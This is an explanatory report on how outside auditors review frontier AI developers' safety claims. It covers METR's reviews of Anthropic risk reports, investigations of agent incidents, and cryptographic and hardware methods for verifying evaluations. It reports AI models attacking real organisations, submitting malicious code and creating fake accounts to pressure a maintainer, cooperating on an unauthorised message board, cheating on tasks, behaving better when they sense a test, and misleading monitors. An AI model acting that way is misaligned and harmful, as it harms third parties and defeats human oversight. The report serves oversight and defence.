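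METR's follow-up questions achieved more, because they led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Anthropic had first answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model penalized for writing down bad intentions may learn to act on them without writing them down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. The doubtful assurance was apparently an honest mistake, but METR had to rely on Anthropic to investigate it.

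METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of "effective compute", a measure of the computation used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Those estimates helped to show how far Claude Opus 4 was likely to exceed earlier models. They were also among the few redacted details that METR considered material to its assessment, so readers had to rely on METR's account of figures it had taken from Anthropic unchecked.

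METR agreed that the risk was low, though it thought parts of the argument were overconfident. Its main objection was that the model might reason about misaligned goals in an "instinctual" way, without writing the reasoning down, and that Anthropic's tests might not reveal this, though METR considered it unlikely. It also thought Anthropic had been too quick to dismiss evaluation awareness, the possibility that a model recognises a test and behaves better than usual. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. The published version lists three and nine, partly because Anthropic had improved its report in the meantime. Of the four claims, the review mostly supports the last, that the conclusion about risk is sound, and offers much less support for the accuracy of the results behind that conclusion.

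### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) took less time than METR's first review. METR received the report on 11 February 2026 and sent Anthropic a draft review two weeks later, after reading the unredacted text and asking more than two dozen questions.

METR again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but with more reservations. Its main disagreement this time was about evaluation awareness, which might have weakened the results of Anthropic's behaviour tests. METR marked itself "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. It also said that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, a reassurance that a reviewer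 working before release would not have.

METR and Anthropic also differed over a staff survey. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that they could no longer show what it was unable to do. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on asking 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. It reported that none of them thought so. METR pointed out that three had first answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic had contacted all five, and METR wrote that they then changed their answers.

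That was not quite right either. METR learned more when it reviewed a related Anthropic report on the risk that AI will automate scientific research. It began the review on 6 March and sent Anthropic the final versions on 27 April. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that one of the five never answered the question directly. In fact, 15 people had given the lowest answer, some after a follow-up, and one had not clearly answered.

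The lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", was also too broad to support Anthropic's conclusion, because an employee who put the chance at 45 per cent would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 1 per cent. METR also objected to the survey's title and wording, which might have nudged staff towards playing down the model's abilities. METR saw the survey questions but only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

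METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but concluded that Anthropic's report did not establish this. METR based its own judgment on its measurements of the model and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had only had the report. An auditor's answer could therefore depend on whether it is asked if the risk is low or if the company's evidence shows that it is.

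### Redactions and the right to veto

In 2025, Anthropic asked METR to comment on its redactions, which gave readers an outside review of them that the DSA does not provide. METR confirmed that the redactions were small, were each marked in the public version, and covered matters such as training methods and data filtering. It judged them justified on balance.

METR was slightly more critical of the five redactions it examined in the Opus 4.6 report. Anthropic had said that four of them protected intellectual property, but METR found that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information and no intellectual property. METR also thought Anthropic could publish part of one passage with little downside. None of the redacted text had much influence on METR's conclusions. This kind of check could help in Illinois, where officials may receive only the redacted audit report.

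A reviewer can approve a report's redactions without considering what the developer left out altogether. METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have included the extra information it supplied privately. The report on automated research had no redactions for METR to assess, but it relied heavily on evidence that the public could not see.

Anthropic also had power over what METR published, because METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement. In 2025 Anthropic reviewed the text before publication and changed nothing. In both 2026 reviews it had a general right to veto publication but did not use it. The only change was in the sabotage review, where METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model.

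A company's veto over publication can mislead readers even if the company doesn't edit the reviews, because readers see only the ones it allowed. METR had some protection because it could say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the report, so people could have noticed if no review appeared. METR wants future agreements to let developers redact sensitive details but not block publication.

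METR (2026) also published separate reviews of the original and revised sabotage reports, and recommends that readers start with the original. Comparing the reviews shows what outside criticism achieved, since METR dropped two significant and six minor issues after Anthropic's revisions. Someone who read only the final review would not know this.

### Reviews of other developers

OpenAI had completed a similar assurance checklist when METR evaluated GPT-5, so that evaluation also relied partly on the developer's written statements. METR later assessed another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, before its release in November 2025 (METR progress report, 2025). A reviewer who works before release may be able to influence the release decision, but has no record of public use to compare with the test results.

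Timing matters even more when a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public, because anyone can download the model and train away its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. Brundage and colleagues cite an outside review of OpenAI's safety work for its open-weight gpt-oss models as an early example of reviewers examining a company's own risk assessment. Once the models are published, outsiders can rerun many tests without OpenAI's permission, but it is then too late to stop the release.

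In 2026 METR extended its reviews to several companies at once. Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR on the project, says the reviews covered Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. METR had technical access to their models and read non-public information about capabilities, behaviour and safeguards. It wrote a private report for each company and a public report of more than 300 pages about the whole industry.

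This addressed one of the gaps in the December 2025 survey, because METR had planned to assess each company as an organisation rather than a single model. But a reader who wants to know whether one company's safeguards are adequate may need the private report, because an industry-wide finding can be accurate without showing which company has the problem. Companies that dislike a review could also withhold the model access and tokens (the units in which developers measure use of a model) that METR says its partners have supplied.

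Reviewers sometimes get deeper access. METR lists a test of how Anthropic monitors its own AI agents among its published work. A separate METR report, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), describes gaps that METR found in OpenAI's equivalent monitoring during three weeks of deep access. OpenAI has since widened that monitoring.

### Investigating what has already happened

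Reviewers of an incident have a more definite question than reviewers of a risk rating, because there are records of what the models did. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's premises over a total of six days.

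The three investigators established that the agents had cooperated on an unauthorised message board. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) puts the number of agents at about 1,200. Even if all three worked all six days, each would have had to cover about 67 agents a day to read every record. They presumably relied on samples or automated searches for much of the work.

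OpenAI also set the investigation's dates, 7 to 13 July, which it defined as part of the incident, so the findings provide little evidence about whether anything similar happened earlier or later. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to the conclusions. That assurance is useful for the report's text, but it doesn't cover records from outside the agreed week. When the reports appeared on 26 August, Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed some things.

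The incidents a company reports can depend on which records it finds, as a search by Anthropic shows. On 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts (step-by-step records of what a model wrote and did), Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) says the search missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while gathering material to share with METR, and found a fourth incident, from January.

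Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no further incident of similar or worse severity. This is much better evidence than the first search provided, although Claude would not have seen any incident that the initial scan missed. The fourth incident came to light before METR had examined any of the newly found transcripts, because Anthropic had to assemble a complete set for someone else.

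### Two investigations of Claude Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident that July. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times across several models, with internet access on and their cyber safeguards off. In ten of those runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

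AISI and Anthropic investigated separately, shared their findings and published on the same day in October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, which is consistent with AISI's total of ten across all models.

| | UK AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Designed and ran the test | Trained the model |
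| Main evidence | The original transcripts, full chains of thought and new simulations | AISI's transcripts and its own knowledge of the model |
| Main limit | No detailed information about the training | Did not run the original test |
| Possible bias | Had left internet access on | Sells the models it was assessing |

Here the tester held the original records and the developer needed permission to read them, the reverse of METR's position. The two agreed that a few researchers on each side could analyse the unredacted transcripts and a larger group could read redacted ones.

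AISI wanted to know why the model had attacked. In the transcript, Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If the model attacked only because of this mistake, then correcting it should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this in three steps:

1. They took the summary of earlier work that the model relies on during a long task, at the point just before the attack.
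2. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.
3. They let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm anyone.

After about four additions, the model said more than half the time that an attack would be harmful and against the rules. But it kept attacking in every sample observed, even with all 16 additions. With a further section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent.

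The result is a reason not to rely on inquiry alone, since an evaluator who only questioned Mythos 5 would have heard the right answers. Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar gap in five of the other six models they compared, but when they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5. They also warn that a model's bad reasoning can mislead the systems that monitor it. If the model wrongly explains that its target is simulated, a monitor may accept the explanation, and an auditor who checks only the monitor's alerts will then find nothing.

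AISI could not explain what in the training caused the gap. It suggested the training might carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but said that testing this would require detailed information about the training process.

Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models realised they were being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues think this awareness may explain part of the improvement in Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in a test. Settling the question would require a test that the model can't distinguish from real work, and probably Anthropic's training records as well. AISI is giving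 METR the transcripts for a third, independent review.

The same difficulty affects AISI's tests of unreleased models. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in pre-release tests, this OpenAI model attacked more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI later left GPT-6 Astra out of part of the Mythos 5 study because it recognised simulations too often. A model that recognises a simulation may attack more freely than it would in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat such attacks as important evidence, since some models also describe real situations as simulated.

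### Tests, arguments and the developer's word

The reviews with the most detailed public accounts differ mainly in how much the reviewer could test without the developer's help.

| Review | Tests by the reviewer | Taken from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Opus 4 and 4.1 | Earlier measurements of the length of task the models could complete | Checklist answers, compute estimates, results of behaviour tests |
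| METR on sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Similar measurements and early results from unreleased tests | Details of training, results of behaviour tests |
| METR on automated research | Similar measurements | Survey questions and summaries of follow-ups |
| Järviniemi and colleagues on Mythos 5 | The original test, replays and 100 new simulated scenarios | The models themselves |

In its three reviews, METR does not report rerunning any of Anthropic's own evaluations to check the score. It used different tests to question the company's conclusions. For example, Anthropic thought its efforts to give Opus 4.6 an honest character had been largely effective, but METR had found 19 runs in which the model cheated on its tasks, compared with five for the previous model. METR cautioned that it had used different set-ups and detection methods for the two models, but the cheating was still a reason to doubt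 that Anthropic's tests had caught everything.

METR did its most thorough work on Anthropic's arguments. It separated the main claims, rated the reasoning and evidence for each, and explained where a step didn't follow. In the 2025 report, Anthropic treated the model's weakness against attempts to trick it as a sign that it could not carry out complex plans, and METR replied that the two have little to do with each other. An outsider can make this kind of criticism by reading carefully, and anyone with the public report can check whether it is fair.

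METR had to rely on Anthropic's word for much of the rest, including two problems it could not have discovered from the report. Anthropic told METR privately that one experiment, on whether Opus 4.6 could carry out a hidden task unnoticed, had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. Anthropic also disclosed that an automated check of its training tasks had failed to run on 4 per cent of them. After Anthropic said that staff had looked over the unchecked tasks and found nothing more worrying than in the others, METR reduced the severity of its objection.

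While the first platform audits mostly checked procedures, METR judged the reasoning in detail but had few ways to confirm that staff had followed the stated procedures or recorded the results correctly. It was able to correct Anthropic's account of the survey because Anthropic told it about the fifth respondent. An auditor with the 16 completed forms and the follow-up messages could have checked the result directly.

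## How can an auditor check evaluations without being given everything?

A developer can share survey forms with little risk, but other evidence is more dangerous to share. Copying a model's weights to an auditor's computers gives thieves a second place to steal them from, and a transcript of a successful biological-weapons test could help someone repeat the work. So the auditor has to work out how much access a conclusion requires, then find ways to check the most sensitive evidence while it stays with the developer.

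### Matching access to conclusions

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), in which the conclusions auditors may draw depend on what they could examine. Each level includes the access given at lower levels.

| Level | Access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of a model, its chains of thought, control over its safety filters, a few internal documents, written statements by the company | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Differences between documents and practice; systems the company did not mention |
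| AAL-2, moderate | A partial view of the model's inner workings, samples of training and test logs, full safety documents, decision records, interviews across departments | The auditor reproduced the company's tests, and staff followed the release procedure | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | All models in full, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any system or decision | The company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring |
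| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent audit teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1 the auditor relies heavily on what the company says about itself, and some professional standards would not count the work as an audit. At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on evidence they gathered directly, and also checks that the model they examined is the one the company has deployed. Both levels can expose carelessness, but a determined fraud would probably get past them. The two higher levels are designed to catch deception. At AAL-3, for example, someone other than the company has to pay the auditor.

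Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. These might be companies that, in the past year, have produced a system within three months of the state of the art. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. They very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at higher levels several million dollars a year.

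A high AAL means the auditor's conclusion is well supported, not that the company is safe. For example, an auditor could establish at AAL-3 that a developer's safeguards are terrible. More access also helps auditors avoid answering too narrow a question. With less access, an auditor might correctly find that a public chatbot is well controlled but miss that the developer's own staff use a version with far broader permissions.

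### What the auditor loses when the developer holds something back

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) sorts the evidence an auditor could use into four types. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) then weighs the security risk of sharing each type against the assurance an audit loses without it.

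| Type of information | Examples | Risk of sharing it | Loss if the auditor doesn't get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes | Low | The auditor can't tell who is responsible for what, or plan the audit properly |
| Procedural | Written procedures, system documentation, approval emails | Moderate, because it shows attackers how safeguards work | The auditor can check policies but not the design of the controls behind them |
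| Operational | Staff interviews, incident records, walkthroughs of a process | Medium to high, because it reveals where controls fail | The auditor can't tell whether staff do what the documents say |
| Technical | Test results, system logs, model weights | Highest | The auditor can say almost nothing about the model, and less about the systems around it |

Gomez and colleagues cite audits related to Boeing's 737 MAX as an example of what operational information adds. The company had documented its procedures, but auditors who looked at daily practice found that staff systematically failed to follow them.

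Auditors can reach useful conclusions from less sensitive material if they keep those conclusions narrow. METR assessed OpenAI's method for testing whether someone could make its gpt-oss-120b model dangerous by retraining it. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR relied on documents about the procedure, without seeing the model's weights or running its own tests. It could comment on whether the method was adequate but could not confirm the scores.

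Gomez and colleagues write about internal auditors, who report to the company's board and often work inside its security perimeter. Outside auditors create more risk, so a developer has better reasons to restrict their access. But the last column of the table applies to both kinds of auditor. If a developer can't share technical information even under strict safeguards, Gomez and colleagues want the auditor to offer only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects the conclusion.

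But "technical" is too broad a category to justify a blanket refusal. Homewood and colleagues rate test results and weights as highly confidential, but rate access to a model through its ordinary public interface as public.

### From querying the model to working inside the company

In early 2024, outside auditors of leading models could usually do little more than send a model questions and read its answers. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that this "black-box" access was not enough, for several reasons:

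- A model accepts far too many possible inputs for an auditor to try them all, so rare failures and hidden triggers are easy to miss.
- The auditor can't separate the model from the filters around it. If a dangerous request fails, either one may have stopped it.
- A developer that knows the test questions can correct the answers to those questions and leave the underlying fault in place.
- Some dangerous abilities appear only after further training, which the auditor can't carry out from outside.

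Some researchers have called for "white-box" access, which lets auditors examine and retrain the model itself, and "outside-the-box" access to material such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test findings. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defended black-box access, which only lets auditors query the model, as the minimum for an informative audit because it produces concrete evidence about the particular system. The two positions are compatible. Auditors who can't query the model have to rely on descriptions of it, but querying alone may miss problems that the model's answers don't reveal.

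Since then, the debate has shifted from access to the model towards access to the company. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), leaders of frontier AI companies committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is preparing to do this kind of work, so it stands to benefit if the argument is accepted. But the basic point is hard to dispute, because a test just before release comes too late to prevent anything the model did during development.

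*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends starting with three subjects: how developers monitor their internal AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. It also recommends that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every three months.

OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but wrote that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Even full access would not guarantee a useful result, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. Evaluators would still need to know which records matter and have time to read them.

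### Reading on the developer's premises

The simplest way to protect sensitive records is to let the auditor read them only in an environment the developer controls. In the "clean room" that Gomez and colleagues describe, the auditor works on a virtual desktop with no outside network, and the developer disables copying and screen capture and logs everything the auditor does. For the most sensitive material, the auditor must work in a secure room at the developer's headquarters. Companies use similar arrangements before mergers, when each needs to examine the other's secrets without taking them away.

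This method lets the auditor judge the original record instead of a summary, but it doesn't prove that the developer put every relevant record in the room. A complete log of the auditor's activity would also reveal the auditor's tests to the developer. Brundage and colleagues want secure environments to stop developers from observing these tests, because a developer that knows the tests can prepare for them. The developer and auditor could have a third party hold the log and open it only if someone suspects a leak.

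Reviewers have already had forms of supervised access to frontier models, as in the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Earlier, OpenAI let Apollo Research read the hidden chains of thought of its o3 and o4-mini models for a limited time and at a limited rate.

### An intermediary who has read the original

When an auditor can't read a passage even on site, or the public wants to know what a developer blacked out, a trusted intermediary can read the redacted and unredacted versions and report whether the missing text would change the conclusion. For example, a biologist with a security clearance could confirm that a redacted transcript records a failed attempt to design a pathogen.

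METR has acted as an intermediary for readers of Anthropic's risk reports, although it judged only the redactions and not what Anthropic left out altogether. Readers also have to trust the intermediary's judgement, so it matters who chose and paid it. Brundage and colleagues propose that, at AAL-3, an oversight body should receive the unredacted audit reports and have the power to inspect the audit itself.

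They also suggest using AI to summarise or analyse information that is too sensitive to share directly. The auditor would need to test the AI first, perhaps by giving it documents with known problems and counting how many it reports.

### Re-running a random sample

An auditor can check a reported score by rerunning a random sample of the developer's tests. Brundage and colleagues include this at AAL-2, partly because it can reveal that a developer reported only its most favourable results.

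An auditor who repeats a developer's test will seldom get exactly the same result, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 95 per cent of dangerous requests, and the auditor repeats 100 of them. If that rate is correct, the auditor will see 92 refusals or fewer about 13 per cent of the time, so a result of 92 is no reason for alarm. The auditor would see 88 or fewer only about 0.4 per cent of the time. A result that low needs an explanation, although the cause may be innocent, such as a different version of the model or a changed setting. The auditor and developer should agree in advance how large a difference counts as a failure.

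A successful re-run covers only one version of the model, and the developer must have kept that version and its settings. Some tests are also impractical to repeat, such as a trial in which dozens of people spend weeks attempting a laboratory task with the model's help.

METR reported no such re-runs in its reviews of Anthropic. The replays of Claude Mythos 5 came from the UK AI Security Institute's own test, not a developer's.

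### Fixing the records before the auditor chooses

A cryptographic commitment stops the developer from changing its records after it learns which ones the auditor wants to see. The developer runs each file through a hash function, a formula that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing a single comma produces a different fingerprint, and with a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the file, and the developer can add random text to the file before hashing it so that nobody can find the contents by guessing.

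To cover many files, the developer combines their fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and continues until one fingerprint is left, which it gives to the auditor. To prove later that a transcript was among 1,000 originals, the developer shows that transcript and about ten intermediate fingerprints. The other 999 transcripts stay secret. If the developer has altered the transcript in the meantime, combining its fingerprint with the intermediate ones no longer produces the fingerprint the auditor holds.

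Researchers have applied the same idea to the calculations inside a model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to a complete record of a model's internal calculations in 5.8 milliseconds and opens selected parts afterwards. zkLLM, an earlier system that proves the whole calculation, took 388 seconds on a model with 7 billion parameters. But the faster method checks only the selected parts and reveals some of the model's weights each time. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports a single run of a related approach on a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters.

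These experiments used older models whose weights are public. Frontier developers do not appear to have used commitments for their evaluation records in an outside review so far, although fingerprinting ordinary files takes little computation and no new technology.

### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. The chip then signs a statement of exactly what it ran. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used this to let a developer and an auditor run a test together without trusting each other:

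1. The auditor and developer check the chip's signature to confirm that the sealed area contains the agreed software.
2. The auditor sends the test in encrypted form, and the developer does the same with the model's weights. Neither can read the other's material.
3. The sealed area runs the test and releases only the overall result, with a signed statement that ties together the fingerprints of the model, the test and the result.
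4. They publish the statement in a public log. Users can later ask for a signed statement that the model answering them is the one that got this result.

The developer can't alter the score or study the questions beforehand, so this method covers more than a commitment made after the test. But the prototype was slow. It ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on ordinary processors at 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for a similar uncompressed model on a graphics processor (GPU). At those speeds, 1,000 transcripts of 10,000 tokens each would take about 63 days instead of 14 hours. Each token also cost about 48 times as much. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with built-in protection to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

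With compression, the auditor also tests a slightly different model. The compressed version answered 51.4 per cent of questions correctly on a general-knowledge exam, against 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed one, though the two tests also differed in other settings. The chip can certify that one model is a compressed copy of the other, but not that both are equally dangerous.

Everyone also has to trust the chip's maker, and researchers have found ways to attack such hardware. Repeating the test on chips from several makers would let readers choose which signature to believe. It would also increase the developer's risk, because a flaw in any one of the chips could leak the weights.

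Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system of this kind on protected Nvidia H100 GPUs, but only with small models that were not in commercial use. Such a system is harder to use with larger models because they have to run across many GPUs. Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the protection did not yet extend to more than one GPU.

### Zero-knowledge proofs and what they cost

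With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can show that a model with a given fingerprint produced a given answer to a given prompt, without revealing the weights or relying on a chip maker. Software translates the model's calculation into a very long list of equations and encodes it so that any false step causes errors throughout the encoding. The verifier then checks a few random points, which will almost certainly reveal any cheating.

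These proofs now take much less computation. Anthropic released FlashProve on 2 November 2026, and its *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents the system as a possible part of a toolkit for verifying limits on the pace of AI development. FlashProve works on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters and publicly available weights. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve's proving time at roughly 71 to 93 times what an ordinary server needs to read the same text.

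*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a rival system that can prove the calculation for a 4,096-token request to a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. Producing the proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation itself.

Such an overhead is too high for every conversation on a service with a billion users, but an audit needs far fewer proofs. At Sable's prices, proving 1,000 transcripts of 10,000 tokens each would cost roughly $160. A larger model would cost more, but probably still little compared with the auditor's fee. Other limits matter more for safety evaluations:

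- Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge. They leak a little information each time, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would give away a closed model's weights.
- The texts are short. Sable handles up to 16,384 tokens and FlashProve 1,024, while an AI agent attempting a cyberattack may work for hours.
- By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the next token after a passage. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard.
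- Both systems prove a copy of the model that uses only whole numbers, because the rounding in normal AI software varies from run to run. FlashProve's copy prefers a different next token from the original in 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 per cent in another, or about once every 11 to 15 tokens. For Sable the figure is 13.7 per cent.

A proof about the copy gives an auditor little evidence about the deployed model unless the developer deploys the copy or shows that the two behave alike in dangerous situations.

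Song tries to avoid the problem by leaving the deployed model unchanged. The provider commits to a record of its normal calculations and then proves a random sample of them, allowing for rounding. At the default setting, the check guarantees detection only of large-scale cheating, and a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering that tolerance to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, which means more computation. The check might catch a company that secretly serves a cheaper model, but it is much less suitable for a safety test, where changing one word from "yes" to "no" can reverse the result.

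FlashProve shows that such proofs can work for models close to frontier size, but nobody appears to have used one to audit a frontier developer's safety tests.

### Opening 60 of 1,000 transcripts

Suppose a developer tests a new model 1,000 times for its ability to help with cyberattacks. That evening, the developer sends the auditor a single fingerprint covering all the transcripts. Over the next month, someone at the company alters 50 of them to hide successful attacks. The auditor then picks 60 of the 1,000 transcripts at random and asks to see them.

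Any altered transcript among the 60 will fail the fingerprint check. The chance that the auditor picks none is

(950 ÷ 1,000) × (949 ÷ 999) × … × (891 ÷ 941) ≈ 4.2 per cent,

so the auditor has about a 96 per cent chance of opening at least one. The developer has kept 940 transcripts secret, and a single mismatch is enough to show that the records have changed.

The chance falls quickly if the developer alters fewer transcripts:

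| Altered transcripts | Chance that the auditor opens at least one |
|---|---|
| 50 | 96% |
| 10 | 46% |
| 5 | 27% |
| 1 | 6% |

Random sampling is again weakest for rare but dangerous results. If the model succeeded in only five of the 1,000 attempts, a developer could report none by altering five transcripts, and the auditor's sample would probably miss them. The auditor would have to open 450 transcripts for a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of the five.

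The auditor also has to control the random choice, and should draw the numbers only after receiving the fingerprint. If a public formula calculated the choice from the fingerprint instead, a dishonest developer could alter the 50 files before committing, then make trivial changes to the others until the formula selected none of the 50. This would take about 24 attempts on average, which a computer could make almost instantly.

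If the developer says it has lost a transcript the auditor chose, the auditor shouldn't just pick another, because claiming to have lost a file is an easy way to hide that it was altered. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason.

Even if all 60 transcripts match, the auditor knows only that those records haven't changed since the evening of the test. The developer could still mislead the auditor, or be wrong itself, in four ways.

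First, the developer may have left tests out or never run them. It could run 1,300 tests and commit to the 1,000 with the most reassuring results. Omissions can also be accidental, as when Anthropic's first search for security incidents missed a set of transcripts. The developer can reduce this problem by committing to a numbered list of planned tests before it starts, which makes missing tests easier to notice. The auditor can also compare the list with records of how much computing the developer used.

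Second, somebody may have falsified the transcripts before the company committed to them, in which case the fingerprint will match the false version. Testing software could commit to each transcript automatically as soon as the test ends, which would leave less time for changes. Secure hardware would offer stronger protection by running the test where staff can't interfere, and re-running a sample of the tests might expose false results.

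Third, the test may be weak. Perhaps the evaluators asked for help with attacks in only the most obvious way, or the model detected that it was being tested and held back. The model could then be dangerous even if every transcript is genuine. Cryptography can't reveal this problem, so an expert has to examine the questions, the instructions and the scoring. These are mostly procedural details, which are often safer to share than the model's most dangerous answers.

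Fourth, the developer may have tested a different model from the one it deployed. It might train the model further after the test, or deploy the same weights with weaker filters. A fingerprint of the tested weights helps only if the auditor can compare it with what is running. Signed statements from secure hardware or proofs of individual answers would help with that comparison. At AAL-2, Brundage and colleagues suggest a less demanding statistical check that looks for characteristic patterns in the two models' answers. All these checks cover only the systems the auditor knows about. The developer's researchers may be using a newer model that nobody outside the company has examined, even if the public service runs the one the auditor tested.

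## Would the platform audit model work for frontier AI?

The DSA shows that a law can get outside auditors into large technology companies every year. Whether their conclusions would be as useful at a frontier AI developer depends on several differences between developers and platforms. The table uses the Illinois law as its main AI example.

| | Very large platform | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
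| Standard | Legal duties, mostly measured by the company's own benchmarks | Mainly the developer's own framework |
| What changes between audits | Features and algorithms of one continuing service | The model itself, several times |
| What a test shows | How the service treats a user or test account | How the model behaves in a test that it may recognise |
| What brings a company into scope | 45 million monthly users in the EU | Training compute and revenue |
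| Who else can check | Researchers with test accounts or platform data | Few people outside developers and government institutes |
| Effect of a wrong "positive" | Harm continues until someone corrects it | Harm may be sudden and permanent |

### Standards the developer writes itself

A developer can make its audit easier by promising less in its framework. Platforms have a similar advantage when they set their own benchmarks, but the legal duties behind those benchmarks are the same for every platform. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted audit criteria that were detailed enough.

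Developers must publish their frameworks, so critics and regulators can press for stronger ones. The experience with platforms only partly supports the idea that such pressure works. After two rounds of published assessments, civil-society reviewers still rated all five companies they examined "weak" or worse on whether outsiders could judge their safeguards. The Commission's guidelines on protecting minors seem to have had more effect. Most platforms now compare their own processes with those guidelines, which appeared nearly two years after the first risk assessments.

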